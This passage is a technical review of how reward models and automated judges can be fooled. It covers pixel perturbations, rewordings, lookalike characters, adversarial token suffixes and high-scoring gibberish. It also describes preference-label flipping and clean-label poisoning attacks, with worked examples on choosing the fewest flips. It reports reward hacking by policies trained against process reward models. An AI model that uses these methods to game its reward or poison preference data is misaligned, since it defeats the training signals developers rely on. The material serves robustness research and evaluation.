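When a score starts near its maximum, a small rise can understate how sensitive it is. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the LLaVA judge's yes/no score rose by 35.6 points, while another of its scores, based on many small questions about the picture, rose by only 10.7. But the second score started at 87.4, so it could gain at most 12.6 points. The first score gained 96 percent of the points available to it and the second gained 85 percent, so they are much closer in sensitivity than the raw figures suggest. A high starting score doesn't explain the small rise in the same judge's written rating, which started at 89.2 and gained only 0.7 of a possible 10.8 points.

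A ceiling on the score can also remove the gradient. If a system passes its raw score through the logistic function, a raw score of 20 becomes exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed slope is zero. Searching on the raw score avoids this. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss usually output an unbounded score, so the problem mostly affects automated judges and models with an added step that bounds the score.

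Some reversals are correct because the change made the response better or worse. The report should include the number of such pairs that people identified by comparing the responses and excluded from the errors.

### A failed search and a certificate

Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A search that finds no attack can't show this. Khanmohammadi and colleagues give an example where a second model checks the first one's answers. They measured how often the checker gives a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. The checker scored 0.655 on unchanged images. This fell only to 0.571 on images designed to fool just the first model, but to 0.480 when the attacker could query the checker's scores and to 0.287 when the attacker could use its gradients.

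If a search reverses none of 300 randomly chosen pairs, its true success rate on similar pairs is probably below 1 percent. A better search could still have a higher success rate, and testing the first search on more pairs wouldn't rule that out.

A search gives a lower bound on the worst-case score change, and a certificate, such as a proven Lipschitz bound, gives an upper bound. Suppose PGD raises the score of the lower-scoring response by 0.8, and a certificate rules out any rise above 2.5. The preference can reverse if the original margin between the two responses was 0.5, but not if it was 3. If the margin was 1.5, these two results aren't enough to tell whether the preference can reverse.

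Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs when available, but they note that a proof usually covers only the particular inputs tested, and that most proof methods in 2019 needed a specially designed network. For text, if the permitted changes form a short list, such as 200 fixed ways of altering spaces and punctuation, the tester can score all of them and find the worst one exactly.

### Two sets of results and their verdicts

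The following figures are invented. Two teams each test an image reward model against the claim about 4/255, using the same 400 pairs, which both models rank correctly. They perturb only the lower-scoring image in each pair. PGD takes 100 steps from each of ten random starts. "Change" is the median absolute change in score divided by the model's median margin.

| Test | A: change | A: reversed | B: change | B: reversed |
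|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, scored again | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |
| High-quality JPEG | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Random noise, 4/255, best of 1,000 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.05 | 3% |
| One step, 4/255 | 0.50 | 26% | 0.20 | 11% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.17 | 9% | 0.01 | 1% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.33 | 18% | 0.01 | 1% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.65 | 34% | 0.02 | 1% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 1.25 | 60% | 0.05 | 3% |
| PGD, 4/255, 200 steps | 0.65 | 34% | 0.02 | 1% |
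| PGD, no limit | 8.30 | 100% | 0.30 | 16% |

Model A fails the test. PGD reverses 136 of the 400 preferences at 4/255. People review all 136 and agree with the model's new ranking in 6 cases, which leaves 130 errors, or 32.5 percent. Sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so the rate is still far above the claimed maximum of 5 percent, and a better search could only raise it. The saved files give the same scores as the search did, more steps make no difference, and the failures increase with the budget.

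Model B appears to pass, with 1 percent of preferences reversed, only because its test is broken. PGD does worse than a single step and worse than random noise, and it reverses only 16 percent of preferences even with no limit on the perturbation. Doubling the number of steps changes nothing, which on its own would have looked reassuring. The code rounds the image to 8 bits after every step, and each step is only a quarter of a pixel level, so the rounding erases every step and the search never leaves its random starting points. When the team rounds only once, at the end, PGD reverses 19 percent at 4/255, and model B fails too.

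If the corrected search had still reversed only 1 percent of the preferences, and the other checks had come out well, the team could have written that the claim held under 100-step PGD with ten random starts on these 400 pairs. Claiming that 99 percent of the preferences are safe at 4/255 would still have required a certificate.

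## What tests of reward models and automated judges have found

Tests of reward models and automated judges differ in how they limit the input. Some cap the change to each pixel of an image. Others allow any rewording that preserves a text's meaning, or cap the number of tokens that a search may add. The least restricted tests search over any text for a high score. Researchers have found large errors with all of these tests, but only those that start from an original and limit the change to it can measure sensitivity to small changes.

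### Images changed by at most 8/255

Wang and colleagues had two judges, LLaVA and Qwen, each score their 750 images generated by DALL-E 3 in six ways. VQAScore uses a single yes/no question about whether the image shows the prompt. DSG and TIFA split the prompt into many small questions about objects, attributes and relations, and some of TIFA's are multiple choice. With the other three methods, VIEScore, T2I-CompBench++ and a prompt from an earlier study of visual biases in judges, the judge writes a rating.

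The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the perturbation. "Share" is the rise divided by the largest rise possible from the starting score.

| Scoring method | LLaVA | Share | Qwen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore (one yes/no question) | 63.0 → 98.6 | 96% | 75.4 → 89.0 | 55% |
| DSG (many yes/no questions) | 87.4 → 98.1 | 85% | 82.4 → 96.6 | 81% |
| TIFA (many mixed questions) | 84.8 → 94.0 | 60% | 87.8 → 96.6 | 72% |
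| VIEScore (written rating) | 89.2 → 89.9 | 7% | 82.0 → 93.2 | 62% |
| T2I-CompBench++ (written rating) | 84.3 → 88.3 | 26% | 83.4 → 94.6 | 67% |
| Bias-study prompt (written rating) | 84.8 → 88.3 | 23% | 81.0 → 94.0 | 68% |

Gaussian noise changed each of the twelve averages by at most 0.8 points. The large rises in VQAScore and DSG are unsurprising because the search targeted "yes" answers. Qwen's written ratings rose by 11 to 13 points, which is stronger evidence of a general weakness because the search did not target any of the three rating prompts.

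LLaVA's written ratings rose much less, and VIEScore hardly changed. This may be because LLaVA's ratings depend little on the picture, rather than because they are robust. Blurring the images changed its three ratings by less than 0.8 points, while it lowered Qwen's by between 7.2 and 12.0. In a variant of the search, Wang and colleagues pushed LLaVA towards writing a top score instead of "yes", and VIEScore still rose by only 0.6.

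Printing the prompt across the picture in translucent letters, a change anyone could see, raised scores less than the perturbation did. It raised LLaVA's VQAScore by 7.9 points, compared with 35.6 for the perturbation, and raised no other average by more than about one point. In tests of Qwen with four of the scoring methods, increasing the perturbation budget above 12/255 added little, perhaps because the scores were already above 90 at 8/255.

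Ordinary image processing removed part of the effect. The perturbation raised Qwen's VQAScore by 13.6 points without processing, 11.7 after JPEG compression and 4.5 after a random crop. When Wang and colleagues included such processing in the search for a perturbation, the score rose 12.4 points after a crop.

All of these results are averages of single-image scores. Without preference pairs, they don't show how many rankings would reverse.

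### From prompted judges to trained reward models

A trained reward model usually starts from a general-purpose network, so a weakness in that network could survive the training. Wang and colleagues tested this indirectly by computing perturbations on one model and applying them to another. Perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the VQAScore of the 13-billion-parameter version from 67.4 to 80.8. Perturbations computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the written ratings of the 32-billion-parameter version by 3.6 to 6.1 points.

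The evidence for transfer outside the model family is much weaker. The same Qwen perturbations raised GPT-5's three written ratings by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.02 points. Wang and colleagues call the transfer robust, but they give no noise baseline for GPT-5, and noise alone moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ratings by up to 0.8 points, so the GPT-5 rises could be chance.

One of their tests included a model with preference training, LLaVA-Reward, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL. Perturbations computed on Qwen2.5-VL raised LLaVA-Reward's average score from 34.8 to 61.7, while Gaussian noise raised it only to 36.7. The images came from a set of unsafe pictures and the score measured safety, so the size of the rise doesn't indicate how much an image-quality score would change. But the result does show that preference training does not always remove a weakness in the underlying model.

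ImageReward, which was not among their judges, has an unbounded score, so the point increases above can't be converted into increases in its score. But a perturbation computed on BLIP, a public network for images and text, might still affect ImageReward, because Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP and kept some of BLIP's layers fixed during training. A direct test could use the gradient of ImageReward's own score, which Xu and colleagues already pass back through the generated picture to train an image generator.

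The ranking of six generators shows roughly how large a rise in score would change their order. The top three averaged 0.261, 0.246 and 0.211. A perturbation that added just over 0.05 to the average of the third, DALL-E 2, would have put it first. CogView 2, which came last, averaged −1.238 and would have needed a rise of about 1.5 to reach first place. BadReward puts its altered images into the training data, so they don't test a finished model.

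### Rewording and reformatting text

For text, the broadest results come from *reWordBench*. Wu and colleagues made it from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They altered the prompts and responses in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the two responses unchanged. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding a web address at the end. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors or speech recognition mistakes. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

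They tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven output a score for each response, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one. The table covers three of the scoring models and Skywork-Critic, which picks a response. It shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly before and after each change. Guessing would give 50%.

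| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Lookalike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
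| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| "Bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| "Bad" on chosen code, "good" on rejected | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Replacing letters with lookalike characters changes the tokens in a way a reader wouldn't notice, and it brought all four models' accuracy close to chance. Adding spaces around punctuation is easier to see but did almost no harm.

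The mathematics result exposes a flaw in the original benchmark. Every chosen solution puts its final answer in a box and every rejected one puts it under a heading marked "Answer", so a model can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the scores of the chosen solutions fell and those of the rejected ones rose. InternLM2 was unaffected, so its accuracy on these problems did not depend on the format.

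In the two rows with comments in the code, the accuracy of three models collapsed only when the comments favoured the wrong program. Adding "bad" to every line of both programs barely changed their accuracy, so clutter was not their main problem. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 20 points even when both programs had the same comments.

Models also differed widely on the same change. Putting the chosen response into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, reduced URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87 to 44 percent but QRM-Llama3.1-8B's only from 71 to 68 percent. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original data lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. A slight change in formatting may therefore change which reward model a developer would pick from a leaderboard.

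A fall in accuracy understates the number of reversed preferences, because some pairs that the model had wrong become right. If accuracy falls from 91 to 75 percent, at least 16 percent of the preferences reversed, and the true share could be much higher. Reversals can also raise accuracy. When Wu and colleagues appended phrases such as "and true is true", the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71 to 83 percent, so at least 12 percent of its preferences must have reversed in response to meaningless text.

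Some of the paraphrase losses may not be errors. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrote the prompts and responses, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. A fluent paraphrase can also tidy up a badly written response, which removes a reason for preferring the other one. However, they applied the same fixed transformations to every model, without searching for the wording that would cause each model the largest loss. They expect a targeted search to cause larger losses.

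### Stability without understanding

Rewording has changed the scores of process reward models, which score each step of a solution, much less. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on mathematical solutions, scored from 0 to 1. They rephrased the solutions, made them wordier or terser, and reordered the text within steps. Most scores moved by less than 0.1, and the average changes were between −0.01 and −0.04.

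These figures don't contradict the paraphrase losses in *reWordBench*. Tiwari and colleagues reworded only mathematical solutions, while Wu and colleagues left mathematics and code out of their paraphrase test. The process reward test also had no preference pairs, so we can't tell whether a change of 0.1 would reverse a ranking. The checking procedure may also have made the scores look more stable. GPT-4o first checked every rewrite, and people then reviewed only those that moved the score by more than 0.5. Their review could remove rewrites wrongly counted as failures, but not rewrites that changed the meaning without changing the score.

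Tiwari and colleagues also tested sensitivity, with changes that should lower the score. The table gives the average effects.

| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, for comparison | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

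Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average when a solution contained a made-up assumption. Qwen detected more of these cases, but its score hardly changed when the question was removed, which suggests that it mostly checks the steps without reference to the question. It is less clear which model better detects an unrelated question. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork detects it reliably, with the most common fall around 0.8, while Qwen mostly misses it, but the averages in the table slightly favor Qwen.

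Reward models already had trouble matching responses to prompts in the 2023 sensitivity test by Shen and colleagues, which covered question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. Their accuracy at choosing the right response ranged from 47.7 percent on summaries to 60.1 percent on paraphrases. People reached 78 percent on summaries and 83 percent on paraphrases. Training one model on all four tasks did not help.

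### Adding tokens to a wrong solution

Tiwari and colleagues also took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, and searched for one sequence of tokens that would raise their scores when added to each. They put the tokens after the solution for the two Skywork models, and between the question and the solution for Qwen, which looks for the first wrong step. The table gives the average score after the search.

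| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

The smallest model gave wrong solutions almost the highest possible score when 100 tokens were added. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and did not correct the mathematics. They also raised the average score of eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems that the search had not used, from 0.305 to 0.924. But a single token, the smallest change allowed, added only 0.05 to the original average. This model's failure comes from a long addition, and the test gives little reason to think the model is very sensitive to a one-token edit.

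Tiwari and colleagues found that a single embedding vector had a large effect on the same model, but they put no limit on the vector's size and did not require it to match a real token.

The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score rose by at most 0.065, and Qwen's fell. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the search failed entirely on Qwen, and suggest that its scoring rule protects it. Qwen gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another's falls.

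The search may also have been weak. It was meant to raise the score, but the tokens it found lowered Qwen's score from 0.658 to 0.355, and using 50 tokens instead of one made no difference. The search had to insert something, so it could not keep the original text unchanged, and perhaps every insertion lowers the score. But the lowest-step rule also removes most of the gradient, since only the lowest-scoring step affects the result. For the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens did slightly worse than 50, which also suggests that the search may have missed better sequences.

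The sample is also very small. With no tokens added, Qwen's average score was 0.658 on the eight solutions from 2024 but 0.287 on the eight from 2025, a gap larger than most of the effects in the table. The result for the smallest model is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. Testing whether the other two models are as resistant as they appear would require more solutions, a stronger search and a comparison with the average score for random tokens of the same length.

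### High scores for gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched over any text of up to about 2,048 tokens. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn high scores, but applied a fixed scrambling to its output tokens before the reward model scored them. The resulting text mixed code, repeated strings and fragments of several languages. The search required only the reward model's scores, not its parameters.

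They tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and a sister model built on Qwen3-8B. For each of 100 prompts, they generated eight texts and counted a success whenever one scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama model: mean score | Success | Qwen model: mean score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
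| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, token numbers read with another vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, vocabulary shuffled | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama model gave 43.75 to a text full of repeated programming terms and 30.63 to GPT-5's story. On average, the shuffled gibberish scored 26.3 points higher than the GPT-5 answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap would mean odds of about 260 billion to one that a person prefers the gibberish.

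The random tokens scored badly, so these reward models do not favour all strange text. Before training, only 1.1 percent of the shuffled texts outscored GPT-5 on the Llama reward model, so shuffling alone was not enough. Training was needed to find the particular patterns that this model scores highly.

Ordinary training is unlikely to arrive at the same texts. It doesn't scramble the language model's output, and it often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. Their results show that some texts get high scores that are badly wrong, and that a search using only the scores can find them. *Reward Under Attack* gives some evidence on whether a normal training run also finds such errors.

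### High rewards for wrong solutions in training

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on AIME 2024 problems, using a process reward model's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The paper's summary combines results from the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent.

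The large rise in reward without a matching rise in accuracy is the problem. Low accuracy alone proves little here, because AIME problems are hard and a model this small might fail to learn them even from a perfect reward.

The two runs failed in different ways. Under the Qwen reward model, the language model learned to write only a stock sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The mistake was using the absence of errors as the whole reward. The reward model was supposed to detect the first wrong step, and a solution with no mathematics has none, so a score of 1 for that sentence was reasonable.

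With Skywork as the reward model, the language model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased some of its answers to AIME 2025 problems, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43 percent of the gain from training, to style. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but it could come from false steps that the reward model accepts in any wording rather than from better reasoning.

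That fall is much larger than the one in the earlier paraphrase test, where rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by an average of only 0.02. The two tests used different Skywork models, but the difference suggests that rewording can lower scores much more for text written to score highly on a reward model than for ordinary text. A developer who plans to train against a reward model should therefore repeat the paraphrase test on outputs from the training run.

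### Why unbounded failures do not measure sensitivity

A search for gibberish that scores highly does not start from an original text, so there is no perturbation to measure and only one score to report. A high score for gibberish is still a serious error, but it can occur in a reward model whose scores barely change under small edits.

For the Llama model, turning one of the random sequences into one of the shuffled gibberish texts one token at a time would take about 2,048 replacements and, going by the averages, raise the score from −3.4 to 43.8. At least one replacement must therefore raise the score by 47.2/2,048, or about 0.023, but none has to raise it by more. If no one-token edit moved this model's score by more than 0.023, reversing a preference with a margin of 1 would take at least 44 edits to one response. The model would then pass almost any test based on a few edits and could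 still give gibberish a score of 43.8.

Zhang and colleagues cut some of the gibberish short and scored what was left. The average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048. It therefore rose by about 23 points or more over 256 tokens, so at least one of those tokens must have added about 0.09 or more. They measured only every 256 tokens, so the rise could be gradual or could come almost entirely from one token. Even a large jump from one token would show only that the model is sensitive near gibberish, not that it is sensitive near ordinary answers.

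Conversely, a reward model might give every kind of gibberish a low score and still reverse many close preferences after a paraphrase, so passing one kind of test does not show that a model would pass the other.

Which failure matters more depends on the use. In reinforcement learning, the language model can move far from its original responses, so high scores for text unlike ordinary writing are a direct danger. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also searches for such errors, but in readable text. Small-change failures matter most where people look at the outputs as well as the scores, as in a contest or a public ranking. A person who reads the winning entry will notice a page of gibberish, but may well miss a few lookalike letters or a change of 8/255 to a picture.

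## Changing inputs compared with changing preference labels

An attacker with access to the training data can change the reward model itself, not just the score of one altered input. Label flipping reverses the recorded preference in some training pairs. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker submits altered images or texts for honest annotators to label, and the model learns something false from labels that look right.

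### What each intervention needs and leaves behind

| | Changed input to a finished model | Flipped training labels | Altered training inputs, honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | One output to submit, and the model's gradients or scores for a strong search | Some of the annotations | Some of the outputs sent for annotation, and a good guess at the model's encoder |
| Unit of budget | ε for each input | Share of pairs | Share of pairs, and ε for each altered input |
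| Persistence | Ends with that input | Lasts until someone retrains on clean data | Lasts until someone retrains on clean data |
| Reach | The altered output | Any output with features that the flipped pairs affect | Any output with features that the altered pairs affect |
| What a person could notice | A difference from the original | A preference they don't share | A difference from the original |

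Retraining the reward model may not undo all the damage, because a generator already trained on the false scores will still be affected until its developer retrains it too.

The last row depends on what the person has to compare, and detection is easiest with something independent, such as fresh labels or the original files. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that label flips add no strange-looking artefacts, because the data items stay the same. The labels are hard to check because people disagree about preferences. At the rate of disagreement among the InstructGPT labelers, a second person would dispute about 27.4 percent of honest labels, and flipping 2 percent of the labels at random would raise that to only about 28.3 percent. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening can't reliably pick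 out the flipped pairs. With an altered training image, a second person would agree with the label, but the pixels differ from an original that the auditor has probably never seen.

The budgets are harder to compare than the other rows, because no formula converts an ε into a share of pairs. The claim that a reward model is more vulnerable to flipped labels than to changed pixels is meaningful only if it states both budgets and the effect. Suppose that changing inputs by 4/255 reverses 19 percent of a model's preferences on a test set, and that flipping 1 percent of its training labels reverses 6 percent of them. Changing inputs does more harm at those budgets, but flipping labels could do more at 1/255 and 5 percent.

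Flipped labels and altered training inputs can both be measured by the share of pairs affected. A tester can match the two on that share, as long as the report also gives ε for the altered inputs.

### One pair in a linear reward model

A simple model shows how the two kinds of poisoning differ. Let the reward be a weighted sum r = w·φ, where φ lists the features that a fixed encoder extracts from a response and training adjusts only the weights w. Write d for the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. The margin is then m = w·d, and the pair's Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(w·d), has this gradient with respect to the weights:

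gradient = −(1 − σ(m)) d

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which here means along d, and so raises the margin. Flipping the label replaces d with −d, and the gradient becomes σ(m) d. The shift that the flip causes is

σ(m) d + (1 − σ(m)) d = d

Flipping one pair's label causes a shift of exactly d, whatever the current weights are. An attacker can choose which pairs to flip, but can't adjust the size or direction of each shift.

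Now suppose that the attacker leaves the label alone and moves the features of the preferred response by η. To first order, the gradient shifts by

−(1 − σ(m)) η + σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) (w·η) d

During training, the first term raises the score the model gives to whatever η added to the response. The second term appears because η may also change the margin. If the altered response already scores higher, the pair is easier to rank, so the model learns less from it.

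In this example, w = (1, 0), d = (1, 1) and η = (0, 3). The margin is 1, so σ(m) is 0.73. The last column gives the weights after one training step of size 0.1.

| Pair | Gradient | Shift | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−0.27, −0.27) | – | (1.03, 0.03) |
| Label flipped | (0.73, 0.73) | (1, 1) | (0.93, −0.07) |
| Features moved by η | (−0.27, −1.08) | (0, −0.81) | (1.03, 0.11) |

Flipping the label lowers both weights. Altering the input leaves the first weight's update unchanged and raises the second weight four times as fast as the original pair does. Because w·η is zero, the margin stays at 1 and the first-order formula is exact here.

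A search on the finished model would never pick this η, because w·η = 0 and the score does not change. It would pick something like (3, 0), which raises the score by 3. But (3, 0) also raises the margin to 4, which shrinks the gradient to about (−0.07, −0.02), so the model learns less from the pair than it did before the change. This change is too large for the first-order formula, which gets even the sign of the shift in the first weight wrong. The perturbations that matter most after training can therefore be quite different from those that matter most during training, and a model's results on one kind are weak evidence about the other.

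The new weights also affect the scores of responses that the attacker never changed. Compared with training on the original pair, flipping the label lowers the score of a response with features (2, 1) by 0.3 and leaves the score of one with features (1, −1) unchanged. Altering the input raises the first score by 0.08 and lowers the second by 0.08. After thousands of training steps, such differences can change which of two ordinary outputs scores higher.

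An attacker who alters pixels can change the features only through the encoder. The feature change is η = φ(x + δ) − φ(x), where δ has to stay within the budget ε, so a steep encoder lets a small perturbation produce a large η. The sensitivity that makes a finished model easy to fool also helps an attacker who alters training inputs. A label flip uses the features as they are, so it doesn't depend on how steep the encoder is with respect to pixels.

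Most reward models train more than a final layer of weights. For any differentiable model, flipping a pair's label shifts that pair's gradient by the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. This shift equals d in the linear case, but in a deep network it changes during training. The linear result carries over to a simple case of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If each response's log-probability is linear in the generator's parameters, apart from a term shared by all responses to the prompt, that term cancels within each pair. A flip then shifts the gradient by βd, where β is a fixed setting that controls how far the generator may drift from its starting point.

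### How few flips can be enough

The share of flipped labels is a poor guide to the damage, which depends heavily on which labels are flipped. Suppose a dataset has 30,000 pairs, and one response appears in 100 of them, against rivals that are all equally good. It wins 12 and loses 88, so a model that gives each response its own score puts it about 2 points below its rivals. Reversing 76 of the losses gives it 88 wins and 12 losses, which puts it about 2 points above them. Those 76 flips are 0.25 percent of the dataset. If the same number of flips were made at random, they would reverse, on average, only about 0.25 of the response's 100 comparisons.

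The attack would hardly change overall accuracy. The 100 pairs are a third of one percent of the data, so even if the model got all of them wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.33 percentage points.

Randomly flipping labels across the whole dataset mostly weakens preferences without reversing them. If people prefer one response 88 percent of the time, flipping 2 percent of the labels at random lowers the recorded rate to about 87 percent, and the reward margin falls from 2 to 1.86. The order reverses only when more than half of the labels are flipped.

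The linear model also shows how to count the flips that a given target requires. At the end of training, the gradients of all the pairs add up to zero. For training to end at weights w* that the attacker wants, the flipped pairs have to satisfy

sum of d over the flipped pairs = sum of (1 − σ(w*·d)) d over all pairs

where d follows the original labels on both sides. With a single feature and 1,000 pairs, let d be 1 in 731 pairs and −1 in the other 269. Clean training gives a weight of 1. To bring it to 0, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (731 − 269) = 231, so the attacker has to flip 231 of the pairs in which d is 1.

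A less careful attacker might flip 300 of those pairs and 69 of the others. The total is still 231, and training ends at the same weight, but the attack takes 369 flips. The 69 flips in one direction cancel 69 in the other, so removing both sets would not change the result. Researchers have generalised this idea by treating the search for the fewest flips as a convex optimisation problem with linear constraints. Their method gives lower and upper bounds on the number of flips needed, and it can remove flips from an existing attack while keeping its effect. A published flip rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate needed to produce that effect.

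### Label flipping in experiments

Wu and colleagues let an attacker reverse a limited number of labels but not change the responses. The attacker tried to promote or demote one target outcome. For promotion, the target was usually the outcome that a cleanly trained model scored lowest, which is the hardest case. They measured success as the share of other outcomes that the target matches or beats after training, so an outcome that starts at the bottom and reaches 50 percent has moved to the middle of the ranking.

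They tried several ways of choosing which labels to flip. Some follow the gradient of the attacker's goal through the training process, and others pick pairs that resemble the target. The table gives the best promotion results.

| Training data | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Safety preferences, 7-billion-parameter language model | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
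| Product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The flip rate needed for a given effect varies by a factor of more than thirty between datasets. Wu and colleagues attribute the language-model result to repetition in the data. Many pairs contain the same or nearly the same responses, so a few flips cover most of the comparisons that involve the target, much as in the example with 76 flips. In a dataset of 30,000 pairs, 0.3 percent is about 90 labels. However, the language-model result comes from a single training run, while the other experiments used five.

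The two product-review models had almost the same accuracy on clean data, 92.3 percent for the neural network and 91.5 percent for the linear model, but it took twice as many label flips to make the target beat everything else in the linear model. Clean accuracy therefore didn't show which model was easier to poison. It also didn't fall much after the attacks, especially at low flip rates, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed little wrong.

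Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion in the robot tests. In Hopper, flipping 1 percent of the labels pushed the best outcome almost to the bottom. Attackers also often need little inside knowledge. In the robot tests, attacks planned on a different network architecture did nearly as well as those planned on the real architecture.

The poisoning also affected a language model trained on the poisoned reward. Wu and colleagues picked a random target response, which the model gave less than 1 percent of the time after clean training. Flipping 1 percent of the labels raised this to 93 percent, and flipping 3 and 5 percent raised it to 93.5 and 99 percent. They describe the attack as somewhat less effective here than against the reward model alone. The two results are hard to compare, because the attack on the reward model targeted the lowest-scoring response in the dataset instead of a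 random one, and the two experiments define success differently.

An earlier attack, RankPoison, also corrupted preference labels in RLHF, but only for language models. DPO is also vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. An attacker who uses the model's own preference scores to choose which pairs to corrupt needs only a fraction of the poisoned data needed when choosing pairs at random.

A few dishonest annotators could plausibly produce these flip rates. Wu and colleagues note that their safety dataset belongs to a collection of about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators. If each annotator handled an equal share, four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6 percent of the data, about twenty times the 0.3 percent in the experiment.

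That comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, because the experiment let the attacker pick the most useful labels from the whole dataset. Four annotators see only the pairs assigned to them. With random assignment, they would handle about five of the 90 pairs that the attack selected. In the 100-comparison example, reversing five losses moves the response only from 2 points below its rivals to 1.6 below. The annotators could also flip many other labels, but those would probably help the target less. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who know only part of the data and found that success fell slowly, but the tests used robots and Atari games, where the data may contain less repetition. An attacker who used malware to corrupt many annotators' submissions, or who had access to the stored dataset, would not be limited to a few annotators' pairs.

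### Altered images with honest labels

*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines an input budget with a training-data budget. The attack aims to make an image generator add a chosen concept whenever a prompt contains a particular word, such as glasses when the prompt contains "old". The reward model therefore has to learn to score pictures with glasses higher for those prompts.

The direct attack adds pairs in which a picture with glasses beats one without, which requires control of the labels. The clean-label version replaces the picture with glasses with an ordinary-looking one whose encoder features resemble those of a picture with glasses. Annotators see this normal-looking picture next to a deliberately worse one and choose the normal one. The reward model is trained on the features, so it learns to associate glasses with being preferred. In the linear model, the pixel change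 is η, and the honest annotators' choices determine the direction in which training pushes it.

Duan and colleagues compared the two versions using images from three generators. The label-controlled rates below match their main results for glasses on Stable Diffusion Turbo with 3 percent of the data poisoned. The clean version of that generator produced glasses 11 percent of the time.

| Generator of the poisoned images | Label-controlled | Clean-label |
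|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 92% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97% | 73% |
| CogView4 | 100% | 83% |

The clean-label version, which needs no control over the labels, kept between 72 and 81 percent of the rise over the clean generator. The paper presents the 100 percent rate as a result for BadReward in general, but it appears to come from the version that does control the labels.

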